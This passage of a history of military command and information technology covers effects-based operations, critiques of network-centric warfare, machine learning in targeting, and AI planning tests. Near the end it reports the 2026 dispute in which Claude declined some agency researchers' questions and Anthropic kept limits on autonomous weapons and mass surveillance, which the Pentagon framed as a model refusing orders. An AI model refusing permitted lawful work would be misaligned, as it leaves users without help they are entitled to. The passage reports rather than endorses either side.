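Effects-based operations described how American forces would use the information shared through network-centric warfare to change an enemy's behaviour. The idea came largely from Air Force planners in the Gulf War, including David Deptula. They asked what each attack was meant to achieve. If the purpose was to stop an Iraqi air-defence centre from directing missiles, one or two bombs that drove its staff out might be enough, and the aircraft that would have been needed to destroy it could be used elsewhere.

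US Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for all the services to use together, extended this to whole countries. Its analysts would map an opponent's political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems as nodes (people, places, organisations) joined by links. Planners would choose the effect they wanted, trace the links back to a node they could reach, act on it, measure the result and adjust.

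Imagine planners who want a president to withdraw his army from a province. Their map contains this chain:

1. A power station supplies a port.
2. The port's revenue pays a militia.
3. The militia's leader keeps the president in office.
4. The president will give up the province to keep the leader's support.

They recommend bombing the power station. An engineer can check the first link, and an accountant can estimate the second. The last two depend on what two men decide after a bombing. The unpaid militia might abandon the president or loot the province, or its leader might make speeches about foreign aggression and become more loyal than before. The leader's behavior in peacetime would not be enough to determine which of these would happen.

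The map also grows quickly as nodes are added. A thousand nodes have 999,000 possible one-way links, and analysts would have no data on most of them. They could leave out the links they thought unimportant, but an enemy can use a link they left out.

### Beyerchen: small differences, large results

The historian Alan Beyerchen had argued against this kind of calculation before most of the programmes existed. *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) starts from the mathematical meaning of "linear". In a linear system, output changes in proportion to input, and the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. An analyst can therefore break a linear problem into pieces, solve each piece and add up the answers.

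Squaring a number breaks the second condition. The squares of 3 and 4 add up to 25, but the square of 3 + 4 is 49. The extra 24 comes from the interaction between the two numbers, and nobody could find it by studying either one alone. Beyerchen thought war was full of such interactions, because each side acts on an opponent who is acting on it. He used Clausewitz's comparison of war to a pair of wrestlers, who get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight.

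His main illustration also came from Clausewitz, who had compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released over one magnet soon comes to rest, but over three equally strong magnets it follows a long, tangled path, and a second attempt will almost certainly trace a different one. The pendulum obeys Newton's laws throughout, but a difference in starting position too small for any instrument to measure can change its whole path.

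A simple calculation, which is not Beyerchen's own, shows how this limits the benefit of better sensors. Suppose that the error in a forecast of an enemy division's position doubles every three hours, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 64 kilometres. If sensors locate the division to within 1 kilometre, the error reaches that limit after six doublings, or 18 hours. If they locate it to within 1 metre, which is a thousand times more precise, the error takes about 16 doublings, or 48 hours, so the forecast stays useful for less than three times as long.

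Beyerchen drew on the mathematician Henri Poincaré to describe another source of surprise. People cannot study the whole world at once, so they divide it into slices, and when two slices affect each other, the result looks like chance. A map of nodes and links is one such slice, and its makers choose its boundaries.

Beyerchen did not claim that prediction in war is impossible. He wrote that the overall kind of pattern the pendulum follows can be anticipated, even though its exact path cannot. He also noted that Clausewitz found near-linear relationships in some situations, for example when little is at stake and the population is not much involved. Weather is famously sensitive to small differences, yet forecasts for the next few days are still useful. In the example above, a division might need only 18 hours of warning.

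His evidence was a close reading of Clausewitz, backed by mathematics from other fields. It shows why a war could behave like the pendulum, but he did not measure how fast errors grow in any actual war. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the Naval War College Review, takes the comparison further and puts complexity, not just nonlinearity, at the centre of Clausewitz's theory. In a complex system, the parts adapt to one another. A general, unlike a storm, may change course because someone has predicted it.

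Charlton (1997), an Army officer, complained in *Digitized Chaos* that the Army was adding digital equipment to its headquarters without changing how they planned. Under the official method, staffs compared several courses of action against fixed criteria and picked the best, which works only if they can predict how each would turn out. He wanted commanders to settle on one course early, guided by experience, and then adapt it as events unfolded. Digital systems would still help, because staffs at different headquarters could work on the plan together.

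### Watts: why friction persists

Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of the Gulf War air campaign, gave three reasons in 1996 for thinking that technology could never remove friction. First, people under stress can perceive and absorb only so much, whatever appears on their screens. Second, important knowledge is scattered among many people, some of whom cannot put it into words, so no headquarters can collect it all. Watts took this point from economists' explanation of why central planners cannot run an economy. The third reason was nonlinearity, much as Beyerchen had described it.

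He drew evidence from the Gulf War, which enthusiasts cited as proof that the fog of war was lifting. American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war. Aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. The coalition won easily despite this friction, but its picture of the enemy was far from complete, even in open desert and with control of the air.

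Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessments, had asked Watts whether friction in war had been declining. This is hard to answer because friction has no unit. After a discussion with Beyerchen, Watts suggested measuring how long each side takes to decide and how many workable options it still has, both of which can differ greatly between opponents. This brought him close to Owens's weak claim, since a side that decides in two hours has an advantage over one that needs ten, even if both are often wrong. Watts had good reasons to think friction would never reach zero, which rules out the strong claim, but he could not say how low it might go.

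### McMaster: doctrine that assumes knowledge

H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who later became national security adviser, knew from experience how little a modern force might see. In February 1991 he led a troop of nine tanks over a low rise in a sandstorm, without knowing exactly where the enemy was, and came upon an Iraqi armoured position. His crews destroyed it within about half an hour because they were better trained, had better guns and sights, and fired first.

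McMaster's 2003 paper *Crack in the Foundation* attacked the assumption of "dominant knowledge" in American plans. Army concepts of the time described forces that would see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively. McMaster argued that planners had moved from hoping for such knowledge to designing forces that depended on it. He also complained that war games tended to start with American forces already having this knowledge, so the games could not show whether they would have it in a war.

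A calculation with invented losses shows what is at stake in the design:

| | Losses if the unit has located the enemy | Losses if the enemy surprises it |
|---|---|---|
| Light, fast unit | 2 | 40 |
| Heavily armoured unit | 5 | 12 |

If each unit has located the enemy in a proportion *q* of its encounters, the light unit loses 2*q* + 40(1 − *q*) on average and the heavy unit loses 5*q* + 12(1 − *q*). The light unit does better only when *q* is above about 0.90. When *q* is 0.5, the light unit loses 21 on average and the heavy unit loses 8.5.

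In March 2002, American forces in Afghanistan attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley, after aircraft and satellites had surveyed an area roughly ten kilometres square. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found that this surveillance had located fewer than half of the enemy's positions before soldiers ran into them.

McMaster's argument is harder to answer than Beyerchen's because it does not require prediction to be impossible. He could accept that sensors would keep improving and that commanders would often know a great deal. He needed to show only that commanders would sometimes be surprised, and that a force built on the assumption that they would not be would then suffer heavy losses. To refute him, a critic would need more than a list of successful predictions and would have to show that surprises had become so rare that the savings elsewhere were worth the losses.

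### Millennium Challenge 2002

By then, Joint Forces Command had tried its ideas in Millennium Challenge, a joint experiment that Congress had called for. It was the largest experiment of the period, running for about three weeks in July and August 2002 with some 13,500 participants and a budget of about $250 million. Live units operated at training areas across the United States while computers simulated most of the forces. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force (Blue) fought a Persian Gulf state (Red). Blue's staff had the command's new tools, including a database of Red's nodes and links. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general and a well-known sceptic of these ideas, commanded Red.

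Blue gave Red an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Blue's planners expected that if they destroyed Red's microwave towers and fibre-optic cables, its commanders would fall back on satellite and mobile telephones, which Blue could intercept. When Blue knocked out the towers and cables, Van Riper sent motorcycle couriers, hid signals in the call to prayer and used lights instead of radio to launch aircraft.

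He also assumed that Blue intended to strike first, so he attacked before it could. As Blue's fleet came within range, he launched a salvo of more cruise missiles than the ships' defences could handle, firing from land, aircraft and civilian vessels. With them he sent swarms of small boats, some on suicide missions. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, which in a real war could have killed about 20,000 people. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, later admitted that Red had sunk his navy.

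The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise, but with new restrictions on Van Riper's Red force. They told it to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and did not let it shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command when he learned that exercise staff were giving his subordinates orders that contradicted his own. He later complained that a free contest had become a scripted one.

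General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart. He said that if an opponent kills a force on the first day, the force can either sit idle for the next 13 days or be revived for 13 more days of experiment. This was a fair argument, because thousands of soldiers were waiting to practise airborne landings and new staff procedures. The command could also learn whether the software connected and whether headquarters could use it without knowing who would have won the first battle.

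The defence doesn't extend to the later restrictions. The command's final report acknowledged that the organisers' limits on Red's responses had ensured a Blue victory, so supporters of effects-based operations could not cite that victory as evidence that the new methods would beat an opponent who could respond freely. Critics have to be careful about citing the sinking, because it was also simulated and the number of ships lost depended on how programmers had modelled missiles and defences. Van Riper demonstrated more firmly that Blue's staff had failed to anticipate their opponent, since they expected neither his couriers nor his attack. One game against one opponent can show that such a failure is possible, but it would take many games with different opponents to show how often it happens.

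### Mattis ends effects-based operations in his command

Six years later Joint Forces Command had a new commander, General James Mattis of the Marines. In a memorandum of 14 August 2008, he announced that the command would no longer use, sponsor or export the concepts of effects-based operations, the assessment database that supported them, or the system-of-systems analysis behind the database. He wrote that they demanded unattainable knowledge of the enemy, assumed a predictability that did not exist, encouraged headquarters to control too much, and obscured commanders' intentions with confusing jargon.

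Mattis cited Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, where he thought similar ideas had contributed to Israel's poor performance. That example alone is weak evidence, because Israeli investigators also found inadequate training and hesitant leadership. He argued more usefully that analysing nodes and links could work for relatively closed systems such as a power grid, where planners can measure effects, but not for open ones such as governments and societies. In the example of the port and the militia, he would have accepted the first link and rejected the last two. His position resembles Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between domains that people can define clearly in advance and those they cannot.

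Air Force officers objected that he had condemned a successful method because others had imitated it badly. In a 2009 article, *Effects-based Operations: Combat Proven*, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews pointed to the Gulf War air campaign and argued that thinking about the purpose of an attack did not require predicting a society's behaviour. They were right that a commander can do one without the other. Asking why he is bombing a bridge is sensible, and generals did it long before the idea had a name. Van Riper replied in the same journal that effects-based operations contained nothing worth saving. If the useful part was only clear thinking about ends and means, he saw no need for a special doctrine.

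The order applied only to Mattis's command, and officers elsewhere kept talking about effects. But his command had developed the ambitious version of effects-based operations, and he had concluded that nobody could know enough to use it.

### Future Combat Systems

Meanwhile, the Army had planned much of its future equipment on the assumption that it would know where the enemy was. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, a later commentary on the "persistent temptation" of network-centric warfare, describes Future Combat Systems as one product of that idea. The programme was to supply a family of new armoured vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, joined by one network. The Army at first wanted vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough for a medium transport aircraft, whereas an Abrams tank weighs more than 60. It expected the crews of these lighter vehicles to survive because they would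 find the enemy and fire first.

Edward Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, had asked why the armed forces must give up other capabilities to pay for networks. In this case, they would give up armour. McMaster had warned against this trade, and it became less attractive in Iraq. Insurgents there buried bombs beside roads and set them off at close range, and a sensor that can find a tank at 20 kilometres may not find an artillery shell under a pile of rubbish.

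The programme was also very hard to build. The vehicles grew heavier as engineers added protection, and estimates of the total cost rose from about $90 billion to about $160 billion. By 2008 auditors reported that the software had grown to about 95 million lines, nearly three times the original estimate. Much of it was existing commercial code, but the total exceeded even the largest early estimate for missile defence software.

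In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, announced that he would cancel the vehicles. He said the design relied on lower weight and better information to make up for thinner armour, and did not adequately reflect the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon formally ended the programme that June, after spending roughly $18 billion, and the Army kept some of the drones, sensors and network equipment. The Army never fielded a brigade with the network, so the cancellation does not show whether it could have protected the crews. Cost, immature technology and a change of enemy would have caused problems for the programme even if its central assumption had been sound.

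### What networking improved

The best measurements of a military network came from air combat training. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters whose pilots received information by voice radio with others that also had a data link called Link 16, which showed each pilot where friendly and enemy aircraft were. Over more than 12,000 training sorties, the fighters with voice radio alone shot down about 3.1 opponents per loss by day and 3.6 by night, while those with the data link shot down 8.1 by day and 9.4 by night.

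An improvement of about two and a half times, over thousands of sorties against opponents trying to win, is strong evidence, but it comes from a task that suits a network. Aircraft show up well on radar against an empty sky, there are few of them, and a pilot who knows where they all are has most of what he needs. The trial also left the decisions to the pilots and did not involve predicting what an enemy government would do.

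Ground forces improved most at tracking their own units. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had put satellite tracking devices in many of its vehicles, and commanders could see friendly units as symbols on a digital map. In earlier wars, commanders had worked out these positions from radio calls, in which tired officers sometimes misread grid references. The system did not have to overcome deception, because units want their own headquarters to know where they are. Current plans to connect all sensors and weapons still build on this ability to track friendly forces.

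The Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a 2005 booklet with a foreword by Cebrowski, credited networking with "profound increases in capability and performance". The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* was more guarded and objected to grandiose language that presented the concept as a cure-all.

Knowledge of the enemy in Iraq lagged well behind. On 2 April 2003 a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates on the road to Baghdad. Marcone later said he had received almost no information about the defenders, and the only report he got that night was to expect a single Iraqi brigade. Three came, with 25 to 30 tanks and thousands of soldiers. American units on the move had repeatedly lost their links to the headquarters that held the intelligence. Marcone's battalion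 held the bridge with the kind of heavily armoured tanks that Future Combat Systems was meant to replace.

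## Machine learning and the division between prediction and judgement, 2017–2026

By 2017 the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April the Pentagon started Project Maven, in which software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the recordings. Maven relied on machine learning, which works differently from the expert systems of the 1980s and had improved quickly since about 2012.

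### Learning from examples

Engineers build a machine-learning system from examples instead of writing its rules. They collect, for instance, thousands of pictures that people have labelled "launcher" or "lorry", and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. They then test the system on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training. Learning from examples avoids the work of getting rules out of specialists, which the Defense Science Board's panel had thought might cost more than everything else in an expert system. It also answers part of the computer professionals' argument about common sense, because a system can learn patterns that no specialist could put into words.

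The test pictures usually come from the same collection as the rest, so a good score shows only how the system handles more of the same. Suppose engineers train a very simple system to tell launchers from lorries by their length. Every vehicle in the examples is between 7 and 15 metres long, and the longer ones are more often launchers. Training produces this formula, where *L* is the length in metres:

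probability of a launcher = 1 / (1 + e^(11 − *L*))

The formula gives a 9-metre vehicle a 12 per cent chance of being a launcher and a 13-metre vehicle an 88 per cent chance, which fits the training examples well. Those examples included no buses, but the formula gives an articulated city bus, which is about 18 metres long, a 99.9 per cent chance, higher than for any vehicle in the examples.

Real systems use far more than one measurement, and engineers can add an alarm for unusual inputs, but the weakness remains. Just as an expert system fails where its designers wrote no rule, a learned system fails on cases unlike its training examples, and it may still report high confidence when it does. An enemy can create such cases with paint, netting and scrap metal. Smith's gap between a program's model and the world therefore persists in learned systems, with the training data now serving as the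 model. Officers also lose the list of rules that an expert system could show them as the basis for its advice.

### Plans for an "AI-first" force

Machine learning revived the hopes of the 1990s. In March 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to let any service's sensors direct any other service's weapons. Owens and Cebrowski had wanted much the same network, but the new plan relied more on software to interpret the data. A more recent Army project, Next Generation Command and Control, joins previously separate systems and uses AI to maintain one continuous picture of the battle, according to *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article.

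Software can also match weapons to targets. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten weapons with ten targets, too many for a staff to compare. A computer can find the best pairing almost at once, provided someone has assigned a value to hitting each target.

The current American plan goes further. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) set out to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). One of the plan's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation.

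The memorandum treats speed as decisive. It calls for the forces to receive commercial developers' newest models within 30 days of public release. A board will meet monthly to remove barriers, including testing and certification policies that slow fielding, and can waive any requirement not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what its users intend.

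Delays in updating software can kill people, as at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. But a new model makes old test results less useful. To complete the 4,600 faultless trials calculated earlier for missile defence within 30 days, testers would have to run about 150 realistic trials a day.

The memorandum relies instead on continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days. The Navy's planning software at Pearl Harbor improved similarly, but its developers worked in an isolated room where mistakes could not affect real ships. In *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph published seven months after the memorandum, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems speed up thinking and also redistribute it between people and machines. The foreword warns that replacing military judgement with faster computation will not bring an advantage.

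China calls its own version "intelligentised" warfare, and its 2019 defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. China's leaders have a particular reason to want help with command, because since about 2015 the Chinese military press has criticised some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software might help such officers, but they would also have difficulty noticing its errors.

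Chinese specialists have also expressed doubts. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found concerns about the quality of military data, the security of networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little data from combat. The American memorandum claims an advantage in operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work. But much of that work was against insurgents, so the data would be of little use in training a system for a missile battle at sea.

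### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed the most influential account of which parts of a decision machine learning can take over. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay used the example of a weather program that gives the chance of rain. The program cannot decide whether someone should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much the person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella.

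When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it, so cheaper bread increases sales of butter. In the same way, machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the need for good data and sound judgement. If software finds 500 possible targets a day where analysts used to find 20, somebody has to decide what to do about the other 480. The two scholars conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

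An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do best: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do best: strategy and command |

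Earlier cases fit this scheme well. DART planned shipments with good data and an agreed aim. Patriot's purpose was also clear when it shot down the Tornado, but its rules for recognising missiles did not suit the war in Iraq, and it received no identification signal. The scheme is less useful in advance, because an enemy can move a task from one category to the other. For example, data on how regiments use their radios may be plentiful, but they become less relevant when the enemy changes its habits.

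Who decides depends on whether anyone can specify the judgement beforehand. If a commander can state which action should follow each prediction, machines can apply that decision thousands of times, which concentrates authority at the top. Junior soldiers have to make more of the decisions when the right action depends on local details. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second case to be common, and want junior soldiers who understand politics and can also reprogram a system when an unforeseen problem arises. They ask whether the Chinese army has the technical skill, flexibility and experience for this. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* warns that if US Army commanders at every level consult the same AI, an imperfect model may effectively centralise their decisions even though they remain formally independent.

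Lindsay also compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning. These include many examples with known answers, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Wars are rare, differ from one another and have disputed aims. Lindsay adds that if AI speeds up war, as some claim, the patterns it has learned will go out of date sooner. He thinks war comes closer to meeting the condition that users tolerate some errors, although they tolerate far fewer in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. In his view, useful AI exists despite these obstacles because military information systems work when organisations apply settled procedures to stable problems.

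The theory shows that judgement becomes more valuable, but not that armies will supply more of it. A headquarters can buy software that finds 25 times as many targets without appointing any more officers to consider them. The boundary between prediction and judgement can also shift. A system trained on officers' past decisions to fire or hold, say 1,000 of them, could predict what those officers would have done in a new case, and so appear to exercise judgement. It would have learned how they weighed lives, including any prejudices and mistakes.

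### How sure is sure enough

The rule for the warship captain also applies to a strike on the ground. If *p* is the probability that an object is a real target, *a* the cost of a wrongful strike and *b* the cost of sparing a real target, a commander should strike only if

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a wrongful strike is 9 times as bad as sparing a real target, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. That increase of 0.09 requires evidence 11 times as strong, because the odds that the target is real must rise from 9:1 to 99:1.

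More data can improve *p* but, as on the warship, cannot set *a* and *b*. Records of earlier strikes can at most show which values past commanders acted on.

Even *p* is easy to misread. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 per cent are real targets. It detects 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else:

| | Real targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
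| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects, about 15 per cent, are real targets. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the software as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Software that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. A commander who acted on the flags alone would follow the rule only if sparing a real target were at least 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful strike.

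Further checks help a great deal if they are independent. If a second check has the same error rates as the first but its errors are unrelated, about 77 per cent of the objects that both flag are real. A third such check raises this to about 98 per cent, still short of the 0.99 threshold. But programs trained on the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will an officer who looks at the same blurred image after the software has labelled it "launcher". NORAD's officers could correct their computers because they had separate data. An officer who approves a strike adds little as a check without other evidence and time to consider it.

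The share of flagged objects that are real targets also depends on where the software is used. If 20 per cent of all objects are real targets, as they might be near a military depot, then at the same error rates about 82 per cent of the flagged objects are real targets. A program that performs well near the depot could therefore be dangerous in a town.

### Whether command can be learned from data

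In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) think Goldfarb and Lindsay concede too much. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, which draws general patterns from past cases, whereas command requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a particular set of facts. They conclude that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction.

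Suppose a patrol finds a village market empty on market day. Its commander could use induction and look up what usually followed when markets were empty. The commander could instead use abduction, which means thinking of explanations that would make this empty market unsurprising, such as a warning about an ambush, a funeral or a rumour about tax collectors, and then looking for signs that distinguish them. The right explanation may be a cause that has never emptied a market before.

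Enthusiasts for military AI often cite its victories at games, which have fixed rules and can be played millions of times. Hunter and Bowen reply that in February 2023 a strong amateur beat a program at Go by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board, a tactic that human opponents would have noticed. Hunter and Bowen also cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about a program that beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. It had become so used to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it.

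These cases show that systems can fail badly on unfamiliar problems, but they do not prove that the failure is permanent. Engineers can add the amateur's tactic to the training data, although other tactics may still defeat the system. The claim about logic is also harder to apply to language models, which became widely available while the article was under review. These models readily offer explanations for surprising facts. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the models only imitate explanations from their training text. A headquarters needs to know how often the explanations are right, and researchers can investigate that by experiment without settling what kind of logic produced them. People also make mistakes in abduction, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they explained an unanswered radio warning by supposing that an F-14 was approaching.

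The sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military and technology sectors for his book *AI, Automation, and War*, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). He found that armed forces mainly use AI to process data for intelligence and targeting, and that AI is not about to replace commanders. King's *Digital Targeting* (2024) describes COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020 and American support for Ukraine in 2022. He expects the largest change to be organisational, as civilian technologists move into military headquarters to work beside the staff.

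King's evidence shows how people inside these organisations see their work, but they have reasons to say that commanders remain in charge. His distinction between targeting and command is also open to dispute. According to the notes to Hunter and Bowen's interview with the podcast Angry Planet, "Targeting things is a command decision". A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, points out that King's own material on Gaza describes officers who had so many machine-generated targets and so little time that they could do little more than approve them. A commander may still decide when to begin a campaign and what its purpose is, even if software largely determines who is killed.

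### The case for automating more

Supporters of automation can point to a long record of human error. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, and chose the hospital because it roughly matched the description. They sent its coordinates to their headquarters shortly before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. Computers can compare coordinates with a list almost perfectly, and an automatic check with the power to block an attack might have saved those lives.

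In August 2021 American analysts watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The resulting strike killed the driver, who was an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, with analysts interpreting ordinary errands as signs of a plot. It is unclear whether software would have done better. It could have shown that many innocent drivers follow similar routes, but a system trained on analysts' past conclusions might have repeated their error.

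These cases give more support to automation that warns people or stops them from firing than to automation that finds targets, because a false alarm from a targeting program could start an attack, while one from the hospital check would only delay it. Holding fire is also dangerous when an enemy is firing, however, and the need for speed is as strong an argument for automating the defence against an incoming missile as it was aboard the warship.

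An article in War on the Rocks extends the argument from speed to higher command, claiming that robots, cyber attacks and electronic warfare are making operations so fast and complex that advanced AI should shape decisions at the operational and strategic levels. It also accepts that people may be unable to understand the best recommendations. Go offers some support for this view. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a mistake, and went on to win the game. But people had good reason to trust AlphaGo's odd moves because it won game after game against strong opponents. A general has no comparable record of wars to help judge whether a baffling plan is brilliant or mistaken.

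### Refusals at Google and Anthropic

Computer professionals renewed their objections soon after Maven began. Google was supplying software for the project, and in April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and stay out of the business of war. Lucy Suchman, who had helped write the 1984 critique of Strategic Computing, co-wrote an open letter supporting them. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Maven continued with other companies, and later versions were used in combat. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

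Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had mostly argued that military AI would fail, whereas the Google employees objected mainly to taking part in killing, which better software would not resolve. Their protest changed Google's conduct for seven years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the technology elsewhere.

In 2026 the dispute was between the government and a company's management. The January memorandum required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". In February Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a summary of Reuters and Al Jazeera reports in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. American forces were already using Claude on classified systems. On 3 March Hegseth barred the company's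 products from the department's supply chain under two laws.

The Pentagon argued mainly that a model which refuses orders could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's evidence: Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the concern was reasonable. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent on the company's part, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

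Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. But the court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the two sides disagreed about who should supply the judgement. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has already decided that some outcomes are unacceptable, much as engineers do when they write a firing threshold into a ship's software. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier that is not accountable to voters making that decision for a national army. Anthropic can reasonably reply that nobody has shown models to be reliable for many of the uses the law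 permits, and that a supplier may choose what it sells. The Pentagon's stance is in some tension with its memorandum, in which it accepted the risk of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. It may distinguish accidental faults, which a supplier will try to fix, from limits that a supplier intends to keep.

The two sides describe those limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks and relays CNBC's narrower account, in which the company objected to fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A ban on battle management would cover most of the software that armed forces have tried to build since SAGE. According to the same account, American forces continued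 to use Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic won its other case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion based on the second law. The judge found that the government had punished the company for its public statements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this ruling stands because the second law is narrower and concerns adversaries. Contractors must therefore remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

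On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

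## Tests of AI in planning, advice and war games, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the US Air Force and several groups of researchers tried to measure how well AI models do military work. Others tested whether the people who are supposed to check a machine's advice would notice when it was wrong.

### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. In DASH-2, held that summer, crews had to match a target with an aircraft and a weapon. Developers from six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then wrote software to help. Crews with the software competed against crews without it.

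Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the programme, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Department of War said the software was as accurate as people, and estimated that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

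Accounts differ widely on how many options the software produced. By Claude's figures, it produced about three times as many as the crews, while Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported 30 times as many. According to the department, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, an officer would have to avoid about 90 bad ones for each problem. Checking even ten options at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the unaided crews needed to write their three.

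DASH-3, in September, set harder problems for operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to plan air strikes, find new bases for aircraft whose airfield was damaged, and protect a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, gives the main results:

| | Operators | Best software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
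| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

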